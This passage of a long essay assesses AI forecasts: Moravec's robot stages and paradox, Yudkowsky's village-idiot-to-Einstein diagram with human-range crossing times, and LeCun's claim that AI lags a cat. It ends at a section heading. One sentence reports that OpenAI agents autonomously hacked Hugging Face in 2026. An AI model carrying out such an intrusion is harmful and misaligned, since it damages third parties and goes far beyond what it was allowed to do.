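Moravec's forecast of processing speed was good. In *Mind Children* (1988), he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10 trillion operations a second, his estimate for a brain at the time, before 2010. Virginia Tech did it in 2004 for about $6 million by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers. He later expected home computers to reach 100 trillion before 2030. By Nvidia's specifications, the GeForce RTX 5090, a $2,000 graphics card for games that went on sale in 2025, does about that many arithmetic operations a second, though the comparison is rough because arithmetic on a graphics card is not quite the same as general-purpose instructions. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil 2024) separately estimates the brain's speed from the number of synapses (the connections between neurons) and how often they fire. Its estimate is 100 trillion to 10,000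 trillion operations a second, similar to one H100, a chip that AI companies buy by the thousand.

Moravec was much too optimistic about memory. He assumed that a computer needs about one megabyte per MIPS and that a brain's synapses store about one byte each, so both methods gave 100 million megabytes, or 100 terabytes. The graphics card has 32 gigabytes, about three thousand times less. People who praise the forecast rarely mention this. Scene Wiki's *Hans Moravec* describes him as predicting human-level AI by 2010 and getting the processing power almost exactly right. But the 2010 date in *Mind Children* was for a supercomputer with enough speed, not for a machine that could think.

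Moravec's robots were late. He rightly expected a mass market for robot vacuum cleaners, and the $200 Roomba was already vacuuming floors in 2003. In *Robots*, a talk from about 2000, he predicted that a vacuum cleaner able to map a home and empty its own dustbag would arrive in 2010. The Roomba's maker began selling one in 2018. But these machines do a single job, while the lizard robot was supposed to be person-sized and able to run a program for almost any chore. No such robot had arrived by 2010 or by 2020, and in November 2026 Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* still presented as a proof of concept a humanoid that packs car parts.

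Meanwhile, software without a body acquired much of what Moravec expected only from later generations of robots. The mouse robot's "conditioning modules", which reward it for finishing quickly and punish it for breaking things, are a form of reinforcement learning, which developers now use to train LLMs. In his example for the monkey robot, its owner asks why there are candles on the table. The robot consults its simulation of the household and replies that it put them there because its owner likes candlelit dinners. An LLM can easily give an answer like that, although it could not have physically put the candles there. LLMs also do much of the abstracting and generalising that he expected only from the human-level robots.

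So the order was close to the reverse of the forecast. Moravec was more accurate about when people would be able to talk to computers. In an interview that Molloy (2001) reposted as *Robots Rising*, he expected rigidly programmed universal robots by 2018 and "wily conversational programs" soon after. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but the universal robots he expected first had not arrived.

Human-level robots may still arrive by 2040, as Moravec forecast. He wrote that they would outperform people at everything, intellectual or physical. If they do arrive by then, he will still have been wrong about the stages leading up to them, which the animal comparisons were meant to describe.

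He also said in 1999 what would count against his view that more computing power leads to human-level abilities. We would find skills that robots lack even after they have enough power to match a whole brain. Household work now seems to be one. He thought such a result would mean that brains have some fundamental ability that computers lack. That does not follow, because the robots may only lack good programs, memory or examples to learn from, as Hanson's objection would suggest.

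### Computers the size of a brain

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, made the same kind of comparison famous with a chart of how many calculations a second $1,000 can buy. It marks the points where the curve reaches an insect brain, a mouse brain, a human brain and finally all human brains together. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he expected a $1,000 computer to match the computing power of a human brain by about 2019. He said this would not be enough without the right software, and gave a later date, 2029, for machines that could pass as human in conversation. The chart shows only computing power, not whether any computer has done what a mouse does, but its labels are names of brains, so a reader can easily take it for a chart of intelligence.

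A clearer example of the mistake came in November 2009, when an IBM team led by Dharmendra Modha announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex, the outer layer of the brain. It had about 1.6 billion neurons and 9 trillion synapses, somewhat more than a cat's cortex has, and ran hundreds of times slower than a real brain. Journalists soon reported that IBM had simulated a cat's brain. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist who led a rival simulation project in Switzerland, wrote to IBM's chief technology officer and called the claim a hoax. He objected that the simulated neurons were mere points, without the branches and chemistry that real neurons use to process signals, and that simulating many of them took a large computer but no new insight.

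Markram had a competing project to defend, and researchers disagree about how much of that detail a useful simulation needs. But their dispute hardly matters to whether the simulation reached a cat's level, because the simulated cortex could not hunt, climb or find its way home. Even if every neuron had been realistic, "cat-scale" would have described only the size of the network.

### Does the animal stage have to come first?

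The roboticist Rodney Brooks's *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) makes a serious case for building animal-like machines before human-like ones, based on how long evolution took to produce different abilities. Life began about 3.5 billion years ago, and the first vertebrates appeared about half a billion years ago. Humans have existed for a few million years, or about a thousandth of the total, and have been writing for about five thousand. If the time evolution took is a guide to difficulty, then nearly all the difficulty is in perceiving, moving and staying alive, and reasoning should be fairly simple once those abilities are in place.

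Moravec turned this into a schedule. In the 2003 article he wrote that animals with nervous systems appeared about 550 million years ago and took 200 million years to reach brains as capable as a guppy's. He thought robots had made similar progress in 20 years, ten million times as fast. At that rate, robots should take about 35 years to match the remaining 350 million years of our ancestry.

In the 2000 essay he had supported the same ratio by comparing sizes. The largest nervous systems grew about as much every hundred million years as the memory of large computers grew in a decade. Early fish had perhaps 100,000 neurons about 470 million years ago, and amphibians had a few million by 370 million years ago, while computers went from 100,000 bits to millions between 1955 and 1965. He admitted that equating one neuron with one bit was arbitrary, but noted that a different number of bits per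 neuron would not change the speed of growth. A bigger problem is that the comparison doesn't measure ability, so it can't show that a computer with more memory is any closer to doing what an animal can do.

Biology gives some support to the idea that animal skills are the result of a lot of evolution. Zador (2019) argues in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning. Animals are born with highly structured brains, which lets them learn the rest very quickly. But the genome is far too small to specify every connection in the brain, so it has to contain compressed rules for building one.

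Erdil estimates that the brain's connections may hold about 100 terabytes of information, while the human genome holds about 400 megabytes. Evolution therefore can't have tuned the connections one by one, as training does in a neural network. Instead, it tuned the brain's design and the way it learns. This means a billion years of evolution isn't like a billion years of training, and an engineer who finds a good design could save much of that time.

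Even if the animal stage is most of the work, it could come first or last. It comes first if reasoning depends on animal skills. If reasoning doesn't depend on them, the animal stage comes last, because people tend to finish the easy jobs first. We can't tell which is true from how long evolution took, so the forecast needs a separate argument that a machine without animal skills cannot reason well.

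Moravec thought earlier AI researchers had gone wrong by "skimming off the conscious surface of human thought", when most of our intelligence is unconscious. In 2003 he added that the symbols in a reasoning program mean nothing until a person interprets them. A medical program, for instance, needs a doctor to observe the patient and enter the symptoms. He expected the monkey-level robot's simulation of the world to link symbols to real things, and only then could reasoning be added to produce a human-level mind.

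LLMs are strong evidence against this. Developers train them largely on what people have written, which is about as close to conscious thought as data can be. The models reason about medicine, law and mathematics, and none of them had to control a robot first. A defender of Moravec could answer that the people who wrote the text had bodies, so the models indirectly inherit the results of the animal stage. That may well be true, and it preserves the claim that reasoning about the world has to start with something that perceives the world. But Moravec's forecast required the robots themselves to pass through the animal stage.

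Erdil uses much the same evolutionary history to predict the opposite order. In his account, a skill is hard to automate if it is old and if being better at it greatly helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Perception and movement meet both conditions. Basic communication is old, but evolution did little to improve it, because being good at it is not much use when everyone else is bad at it. Abstract reasoning is too recent for evolution to have refined it much. In December 2024, Erdil therefore expected AI to take over the abstract parts of mathematics and research, software engineering and some kinds of art before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. Two years later, that order has held up much better than the order from lizard to human.

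### Is Moravec's paradox true?

Erdil's argument refines one that Moravec himself published in *Mind Children*. Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has made all of us so good at seeing and moving that they feel easy, while abstract thought, which is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, seems hard only because we are still bad at it.

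Erdil adds that the result is surprising because people judge how hard a task is by how much the best performers differ from everyone else. Mathematics looks hard because some mathematicians are many times as productive as others, while walking across a room and picking up a cup looks easy because nearly everyone can do it.

*Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, makes the most thorough case against the paradox. Nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks, and the examples people give are biased towards tasks where people and machines differ. Researchers have no reason to discuss the many tasks that are easy for both, such as playing tic-tac-toe, and serious researchers mostly avoid the many that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices.

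An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Of 100 tasks, 25 are easy for both people and AI, 25 are hard for both, 25 are easy only for people, and 25 are easy only for AI. Across all 100, a task's difficulty for people doesn't help predict its difficulty for AI. Dropping the 50 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both is enough to make the paradox hold in every remaining case, because each is easy for one and hard for the other.

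The essay also points to computer vision, once a standard example of the paradox. Programs suddenly became much better at recognising objects around 2012, when researchers began to train neural networks on graphics chips. Vision is hundreds of millions of years old, but progress was fast once the method worked. The main scientific ideas dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book appeared. On this view, the fact that movement is an ancient skill is no reassurance that robots will stay clumsy for decades.

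These objections refute the paradox as a general law, but not what Moravec described in 1988, when computers played checkers well and saw badly. The essay's own claim that AI reasoning remains limited outside closed domains like chess is weaker. It suggests that reasoning improves quickly only where a computer can check the answers. Mathematics fits that description, but it is not a small or simple domain. In July 2025 a model from OpenAI and another from Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

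### The rising flood

Moravec's 1998 paper, which contains the retina calculation, ends with an image that conflicts with the sequence of lizard-, mouse- and monkey-level robots. He compares human abilities to a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the mountain peaks. Computing power is a flood that slowly covers the landscape. The water reached the lowlands around 1950 and the foothills in the 1990s, and Moravec expected it to cover the peaks within another half century.

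In this picture, machines prove theorems before they can walk around and handle objects well, whereas in the robot forecast, a machine that can move around and do chores comes thirty years before one that can reason. Moravec could have reconciled the two by saying that early theorem provers were narrow. In Edge's *Ripples and Puddles*, he called computers "shallow bowls" despite their success at chess and proof, because huge searches only sometimes substituted for deeper human thought. General reasoning would still have to wait for the robots, and LLMs contradicted that.

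Moravec's image of computer ability as a rising flood has fared better than his forecast of four robot generations. Computers did become good at arithmetic, chess and theorem proving before household work. The image also assumes less, because it ranks tasks by how hard they are for a computer and does not require animals, people and machines to share one scale of intelligence. Progress can be described by listing the tasks computers can already do, without calling any machine "mouse-level".

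Moravec's picture was wrong about the highest ground. He wrote that machines would be able to interact as intelligently as any human on any subject once the highest peaks were covered, but machines could discuss almost any subject while hand-eye coordination was still well above the water. The landscape also puts social interaction and physical skill at the same height, so nobody could have used it in 1998 to predict that computers would learn to hold a conversation before they could reliably tidy a kitchen.

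## Is the distance from an ordinary person to a genius small?

Moravec's four generations of robots were fairly evenly spaced in computing power, and he treated all of humanity as a single level. In *My Childhood Role Model*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) drew a different scale, a long line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein all near the left end. The last two almost touch, and the line continues far to the right, towards minds that have never existed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a similar diagram in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Urban's long illustrated essay *The AI Revolution* (2015) brought the idea to a much larger audience.

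Yudkowsky was arguing against the habit of spacing mice, chimps, average people, professors and Einstein evenly along the line. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky replied that Einstein looks far off only because all the minds we deal with are human.

### Distance and time

People use the diagram to argue that AI will go from dull to brilliant almost overnight. They reason that Einstein's brain had the same parts as the village idiot's, with perhaps a few minor genetic differences, while a chimp's brain differs far more from both. The range of human intelligence must therefore be narrow compared with the gap between chimps and people, and an AI that matches the least able person needs only a little more improvement to beat the most able one. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets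 The Rising Mouse* (2017), a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, gives an extreme example in which an AI that reached mouse level in 2020 and chimp level in 2030 might reach the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's the next day.

The claim that the distance from an ordinary person to a genius is small is separate from the claim that AI will cross it quickly. If the distance is small, small changes to a system's design should take it from the bottom of the human range to the top. If the crossing is quick, AI should spend far less time inside the human range than it spent getting there. The second claim follows from the first only if progress is steady. AI could take decades to cover a short distance if each step were harder than the last, and it could cover a long one quickly if progress sped up.

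Bostrom did expect progress to speed up, but for a separate reason. In his formula, the rate of improvement equals the effort and skill put into improving a system, divided by how hard the system is to improve. *Superintelligence 6*, a discussion of that chapter, explains that he expected the effort to grow rapidly once the AI was doing most of the work of improving itself. The AI's ability could then rise very fast, however wide the human range is. Evidence of a wide range therefore counts against the diagram but only slightly weakens Bostrom's argument about speed.

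### Similar brains, different abilities

In *The range of human intelligence*, the research group AI Impacts disputes the idea that similar brains imply similar abilities. It points out that runners' bodies have nearly the same design, yet the fastest people run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre runners. Mental performance also varies a lot. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. A 1957 study of research laboratories found that the top scientists were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. These differences may come partly from training or motivation, but everyone compared was already good enough to enter the contest or get the job.

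People with nearly the same brain design can differ this much because a small fault can ruin a good machine. Harmful mutations arise in every generation, and some affect the brain. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* gives the example of a rocket car that is slow because its fuel tank is broken. A mechanic could make it very fast in an afternoon, because nearly all the design work is already done. Engineers who have just built their first slow car might need two centuries to make one as fast. A person with a severe cognitive impairment is like the broken rocket car, while an AI that performs equally badly may be like the first slow car.

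I think this is the most serious problem with the argument from brains. It means we can't learn from comparing people's brains how hard the human range is for AI to cross, as AI Impacts also concludes. The range could still be easy to cross.

The diagram also has no units, so "almost touching" has no definite meaning. Alexander tried the encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with what its body size would predict. Mice score 0.5, chimps 2.5 and humans 7.5. The gap from mouse to chimp is larger as a ratio (five times, against three), but the gap from chimp to human is larger as a difference (5 points, against 2).

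Alexander had once found Yudkowsky's argument convincing. By 2017 he thought the data might better fit an invented "Zoological IQ" scale, with mice at 10, chimps at 20, the village idiot at 50, an average person at 100 and Einstein at 200. An AI improving at a steady pace would then take five times as long to get from the village idiot to Einstein as from the chimp to the village idiot. He found this shocking, but could not think of a better explanation for how slowly computers had improved at chess.

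### Chess, Go and eye disease

The Elo system measures differences in skill between chess players, and a given rating gap predicts the same result between beginners as between masters. A player rated 400 points higher should score about ten times as much as the opponent. A beginner has a rating of about 800, an average player 1500 and a professional 2200. The highest human rating on record in 2020 was 2882.

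In his book *Robot*, Moravec charted the best chess computers from a rating of about 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, a gain of about 46 points a year over 41 years. At that pace, reaching 2700 takes 26 years from an average player's rating and 11 from a professional's. The time to cross "the human range" can therefore be 41, 26 or 11 years, depending on whose rating marks the bottom.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that the crossing took 49 years. This runs from Moravec's starting point, which the paper dates to 1957, to 2006, when a program called Rybka got a rating of 2902. The paper found no source for Moravec's figures. The first complete chess program seems to have played about as well as a beginner, so computers may have spent no time below the human range. The diagram's users expected the opposite pattern, with a long time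 below the range and a short time inside it. Computers gained about 43 rating points a year while crossing the range and about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020, so passing the best human made little difference to the pace.

*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses a yearly Swedish ranking to track chess programs for home computers. The best program was rated 1631 in 1984, a little above an average player, and by 2005 the best was stronger than any human. That took 21 years, not far from the 26 that Moravec's chart implies.

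AI Impacts did similar studies of Go, image recognition and diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs. The table also includes AI Impacts' estimates for three other games.

| Task | Starting level | Final level | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human, 2006 | 49 years |
| Draughts | Respectable amateur, 1952 | Beat the second-highest-rated player ever, 1994 | About 40 years |
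| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Above the best human, 2017 | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft (video game) | Beginner | High professional | About 20 years |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Just below expert | Expert | About 10 years |
| Recognising objects in photographs | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |
| *Jeopardy!* (television quiz) | Weaker champion | Beat a record-holding champion, 2011 | 2 or 3 years |

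Image recognition fits the diagram best, since programs needed more than 14 years to match an untrained person and only three more to match a trained one. On the eye disease, programs began just below the experts but still needed ten years to catch up, so a short distance does not always take a short time to cover.

Both sides cite Go. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI spent little or no time at the level of top professionals, because within about a year programs went from never having won a match against even the weakest professional to never losing one against the strongest. That is true, but in 1997 the best program needed an 11-stone handicap to beat an eleven-year-old. Professionals are at the top of the human range, so the programs' fast progress from weak to strong professional is weak evidence of how quickly they improved from the level of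 an ordinary person.

These cases may not be typical. Most are games, and people tend to stage contests where humans and machines are close enough for the result to be interesting. Computers passed everyone at long multiplication almost as soon as they could do it, so nobody holds contests in it. Including such tasks would make the average crossing shorter. In other fields the start of the crossing is unrecorded because researchers test some programs only against experts, as *AI Performance on Human Tasks* mentions.

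### Language models from 2019 to 2026

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, could write a few coherent paragraphs but could not reliably do sums. The time LLMs took to get from the bottom of the human range to the top varies by field.

Contest programming is the closest to chess, because the website Codeforces rates contestants much as chess players are rated. OpenAI reported a rating of 392 for GPT-4 in March 2023, which put it in the bottom 5% of contestants. In December 2024 the company reported about 2,700 for its o3 model, which put it above more than 99% of them. The rating rose by roughly 2,300 points in 21 months. Chess computers gained fewer points in half a century, although points on the two scales may not be quite equivalent. The best programmers were still well ahead of o3. But in September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems at the world finals of the main university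 contest, while the best human team solved eleven.

LLMs took about two and a half years to go from the level of a weak programming contestant to the top. But most people can't program at all. If the range starts at an ordinary person, LLMs had entered it by 2021, when they could write short working programs, and they took about four years to cross it.

Researchers released a set of competition mathematics problems called MATH in 2021 and tested a few people on it. A computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics scored about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. The best LLM at the time scored about 7%. Google's Minerva passed the student in June 2022 with 50%, and OpenAI's o1 passed the medallist 27 months later, in September 2024, with about 95%. But mathematics extends well beyond olympiad problems, and LLMs did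 not solve famous open problems until 2026. If the range runs from the student to a research mathematician instead of the medallist, LLMs took about four years to cross it.

The fastest apparent crossing of the human range was in law. OpenAI reported that GPT-3.5 scored around the 10th percentile on the American bar exam and GPT-4 around the 90th. It released GPT-4 less than four months after ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. An editor's note added to Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) states that GPT-4 beat 89% of "humans" on this exam and two others. The comparison was with people who had taken the exam, many of whom had failed it before. The researcher Eric Martínez later estimated that GPT-4 was at about the 62nd percentile of first-time candidates and the 48th of those who passed. By his estimate, GPT-4 was about average among qualified lawyers and had not crossed the range.

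In March 2026, seven years after GPT-2, the leading models were better than most people at mathematics and programming but still scored below the human range on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3.

### Was the diagram wrong?

In 2025 a user of the social network X wrote that the idea of a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein had been completely wrong. Yudkowsky replied that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". He later confirmed that he meant the time AI would take to get from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. But he added that this stretch was less than 7% (about five years) of AI's 75-year history. He thought AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, both from 2024.

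Five years is short next to 75, but Yudkowsky expected something much faster. In his debate with Hanson, he predicted a sudden jump in AI ability over weeks or hours, "rather than years or decades". Alexander illustrated such a jump with an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and has proved the Riemann hypothesis by 1 February. Instead, for several years, models were much better than a cow and much worse than a great mathematician. This slower pace gives people years to use and study capable AI systems before much more dangerous ones exist.

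Some critics test the diagram by calling GPT-2 chimp-level and GPT-4 a little above the village idiot. The two models came out four years apart, so if the diagram is right, an Einstein-level model should have followed GPT-4 within about a year. No model was close to that level in early 2024. Yudkowsky's later starting point would move the predicted date to about 2025. Nobody has a good reason to prefer one set of labels, and judged by the puzzle games, models would reach the village idiot's level later still.

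Some defenders think LLMs are crossing this distance slowly because of how developers train them. A model learns to imitate text, and the internet has so much text by ordinary people that a single training run can take a model from nothing to roughly ordinary ability in a few months. Text by geniuses is scarce, so developers need new methods and better data for each further gain. A system that learned without imitating people would have no reason to slow down at the human level. Bensinger and colleagues, who include Yudkowsky, give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. It started with only the rules, and within three days it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten one of the world's best players.

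This is a good reason not to assume that every future AI will take years to cross the human range. But AlphaGo Zero's three days were a single run of a finished program, and researchers had worked on computer Go for decades before anyone could write it. Go also provides unlimited practice and a definite winner each time, which few real jobs do. It isn't clear that LLMs slowed down at the human level either. Their results on many tests have kept improving fairly steadily as developers used more computing power, and in contest programming they climbed from the bottom 5% to the top 1% extremely quickly.

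The claim that the distance is small has held up better as a claim about design. The best LLMs of 2025 had much the same basic design as clearly weaker ones, and differed mainly in size, data and many small refinements. Yudkowsky thought Einstein differed from the village idiot in roughly this way. A shared design doesn't make the difference in ability small, and the refinements took thousands of people years to find.

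Other defenders read the diagram as a claim only about how much room there is above Einstein, which LLMs could hardly have disproved. On that reading, it isn't a prediction of when AI will reach that level. Chess gives some idea of how much room there is above the best humans, at least for one skill. By 2020 the best program had a rating of 3558, so the highest-rated human in history could expect to score about one point in fifty games against it. The gap between them was 676 points, but the best human was more than 2,000 points above beginners, so people covered about three-quarters of the range between a beginner and the best program.

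## Is AI still less intelligent than a cat?

Most people who argue about Yudkowsky's diagram want to know how quickly AI will pass through the human range. Yann LeCun has argued since 2023 that AI has not yet caught up with a cat. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for his work on neural networks. He concludes from this comparison that it is too early to worry about controlling machines smarter than people.

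LeCun has a financial interest in the claim. He left Meta in late 2025 and co-founded AMI Labs, which has raised more than $1 billion to build an alternative to LLMs. But he was comparing AI unfavourably with pets well before the company existed, so that interest can't be the original reason for his view.

### From chatbots to robots

In June 2023 LeCun said that AI could pass the American bar exam but could not load a dishwasher, which a ten-year-old can learn to do in ten minutes. Business Insider quotes him as saying that AI lacked something big it needed "to reach not just human level intelligence, but even dog intelligence". He was again talking about learning that October, when he told the *Financial Times* that nobody had a design for a system that could rival a cat "in terms of learning capabilities", according to PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*.

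By February 2024 the claim was much broader. *Meta’s A.I. Chief Yann LeCun Explains Why a House Cat Is Smarter* (2024) quotes him telling an audience in Dubai that a cat can remember, understand the physical world, plan complex actions and reason a little, "actually much better than the biggest LLMs". That July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told a London conference that AI as a general system was not yet at the level of a cat.

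LeCun's comparison with a cat was not about size. In Dubai he estimated that a cat's brain has 800 million neurons with 2,000 synapses each, or 1.6 trillion connections. GPT-4 reportedly had eight parts with 220 billion adjustable connections each, about 1.8 trillion in all. By the standard of Kurzweil's chart, which labels computers with the names of brains, GPT-4 had already reached the scale of a cat. The estimate for the cat is rough, since IBM's cat-scale simulation had nearly three times as many synapses per neuron, but making GPT-4 three times as large would not have changed LeCun's mind about it.

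In 2026 LeCun became more specific. He said in an interview that AI systems don't come close to animals "at least in their understanding of the physical world and ability to plan" (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*). At a Paris technology fair in June, he granted that LLMs were superhuman at translation and some coding (French Tech Journal, *LLM-pilled*). In July he told another Paris audience that no robot was nearly as smart as a house cat (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

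In 2024 he compared a cat with the largest LLMs and included reasoning among the things the cat did better, but in July 2026 he compared a cat with robots. The evidence since 2024 mostly supports accepting the later claim and rejecting the earlier one.

### Four abilities

In a March 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun named four abilities that intelligent beings need: understanding the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning. He said LLMs either lacked them or had them "in a very primitive way", according to *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*.

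He considers the first the most important because he thinks the others depend on it. He wants AI to have a world model, a program that takes the present state of the world and a possible action and predicts what will happen next. A machine with a good world model can simulate sequences of actions and choose the one that gets it closest to its goal. A cat that looks up at a shelf, shifts its feet and then decides not to jump may be doing something like this.

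That same month, LeCun's slides for a lecture at Harvard, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), listed what LLMs were not good for, including "Reasoning, planning, math" and the use of tools such as search engines and calculators. Developers now routinely connect LLMs to tools. An LLM reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad sixteen months after the lecture, and LLMs solved famous open problems in 2026. Comparing LLMs to cats on mathematics was strange from the start, because cats don't do any.

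LeCun's answer, in the interview with Manyika, is that some systems now reason by producing many candidate answers and having a second neural network pick the best. He regards this as a primitive kind of search and says such systems are no longer "pure" LLMs. That may be a fair description of how they work, but he can defend the 2024 claim this way only by limiting it to a component of the system. People use the whole system, which does reason.

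The comparison is closer on memory. An LLM's connections do not change after training, but a product such as ChatGPT can keep notes about a user and give them to the model later, so it can recall in May what someone told it in January. However, a kitten that misjudges jumps gets better at jumping with practice, whereas notes about an LLM's past mistakes may or may not help it improve.

Some LLMs can plan, at least on a computer. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, mentions that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. An attack like that takes many steps, and the attacker has to choose each one based on what the last one revealed. In a lecture that April, LeCun had said that almost none of today's agents could predict the outcome of their actions. His remark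 in the same lecture that AI was "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" is closer to the truth (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

### How much a child sees

LeCun's main explanation for the gap is that text holds too little information about the world. To support this, he compares the text used to train an LLM with what a child has seen by age four. His calculation has changed a good deal. A terabyte (TB) is a trillion bytes, a megabyte (MB) is a million bytes, and a token is a word or piece of a word.

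| | 2024 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Text for training an LLM | 10 trillion tokens × 2 bytes = 20 TB | 20 to 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 60 to 90 TB |
| What a child sees in 16,000 waking hours | at 20 MB a second, about 1,150 TB | at 2 MB a second, about 115 TB |
| Child's data divided by LLM's data | about 58 | 1.3 to 1.9 |

The first version is from the Harvard slides, where LeCun rounded the ratio to 50. The second is from an interview that Sina's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) describes, where he rounded both totals to about 100 terabytes. The versions differ mainly in the speed they give for the optic nerve. The post about the Fridman interview had already questioned the older figure, citing an estimate of 8.75 megabits a second for each eye, or about 2 megabytes a second for both. Some reports mix the two versions. The Decoder, for example, gives the old speed with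 the new total, which is ten times too small for that speed.

So the child's lead has shrunk from more than fiftyfold to less than twofold, but LeCun still concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. His conclusion therefore can't depend very much on the numbers.

The comparison does show that the public internet's text, which would take a person many thousands of years to read, is not a huge amount of data compared with what the senses take in. Video is therefore an enormous source of training data, and developers of text-based models have used relatively little of it. LeCun makes this point himself, and it is a good reason to work on learning from video.

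Bytes do not measure knowledge, so LeCun's estimate that a child takes in 115 terabytes through the eyes doesn't show that the child has learned more than an LLM. By his method, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour takes in 7.2 billion bytes, as much as nearly two billion words of text. Most of what reaches the eye repeats what it saw a moment before. Text is much more condensed, and one physics textbook contains the results of centuries of observation. People who are born blind get none of this visual data and still learn how objects behave. LeCun told Fridman that touch supplies data at a similar rate to vision. That is a reasonable answer about blind people, but it still means a child can lose about half the data without losing half the understanding.

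The calculation also doesn't explain cats' advantage over LLMs in the physical world. A cat is nearly full-grown at one year and is awake for perhaps ten hours a day, or 3,650 hours in that year. Its optic nerves have about a sixth as many fibres as ours. At the same speed per fibre, a one-year-old cat has seen roughly 4 terabytes, less than a tenth of what an LLM has read. If the amount of data decided the matter, the LLM should beat the cat easily. The cat's advantage must come from something else, such as the kind of data it gets, its ability to act and see what happens, or the brain structure it is born with, which Zador emphasises.

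LeCun's recent research is about the kind of data rather than the amount. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026) describes an October 2026 study in which LeCun and Randall Balestriero found that a small model with good data formed a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size. This is evidence that size alone is a poor way to get a world model, but the study didn't compare either model with an animal.

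Most of the leading models also no longer learn from text alone, since developers train them on images and often audio. LeCun could be right about a system trained only on text and still be wrong about the systems people call LLMs.

### What text could never teach

LeCun has sometimes said exactly what a text-trained model would be unable to learn, which makes his view easier to test than most. The best-known example is from his January 2022 interview on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves with it. LeCun believed that no text explained this, because it is too obvious to write down, and that even a hypothetical "GPT-5000" would therefore never learn it.

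ChatGPT came out ten months later. Both it and its successor GPT-4 answered the question correctly when people tried it. LeCun was probably right that few people have written down the general rule, but he missed how many sentences describe cases of it, such as someone bumping a table and spilling the wine, or carrying a tray of glasses across a room. A program that has to predict the next word in these sentences does better if it has learned the rule.

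A defender could reply that the example became famous, so later models may simply have read the answer. A harder question that LeCun posed in 2023 has the same problem. It describes seven gears in a ring, each meshing with its neighbours, and asks which way one of them turns if you turn another. None of them can turn, because neighbouring gears have to turn in opposite directions and seven is an odd number. GPT-4 got this wrong at first. It got it right when a user told it to think step by step and added that the question came from Yann LeCun, who doubted the abilities of AIs like it. A model that needs such a remark to answer correctly is not very reliable, but it was clearly able to learn something about gears.

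The Harvard slides contain a more general prediction. Suppose that each token an LLM writes has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, and that there is no way back. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token had a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be correct 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts. LeCun concluded that LLMs were "doomed" and that nobody could fix this without a major redesign.

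LeCun admitted to Fridman that the formula makes a very strong assumption, that errors are independent. It also assumes that errors can't be corrected, which is even more important. A person who makes a mistake in the third line of a calculation can notice it in the tenth and correct it, and so can an LLM. Today's reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer and usually do better on hard problems when they write more, whereas the formula implies that they should do much worse. Developers achieved this largely with reinforcement learning, which LeCun's slides recommended abandoning except to adjust a system whose plans had gone wrong.

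LeCun's argument about video has held up better. An LLM can give a probability to each word because a dictionary has a limited number of them, but there is no such list of the possible next frames of a video. Daily Observer's *Beyond ChatGPT* (2026) illustrates this with a pen balanced on its tip and then released. A toddler knows that it will fall but not which way. A program that has to predict the exact picture must pick one direction, and will usually be wrong. The article applies this to LLMs, but the difficulty is for programs that predict pixels, since a chatbot can write that the direction is unpredictable. His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a summary of the scene instead, so "the pen has fallen over" can be the whole prediction.

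### Giving AI the tests that psychologists give animals

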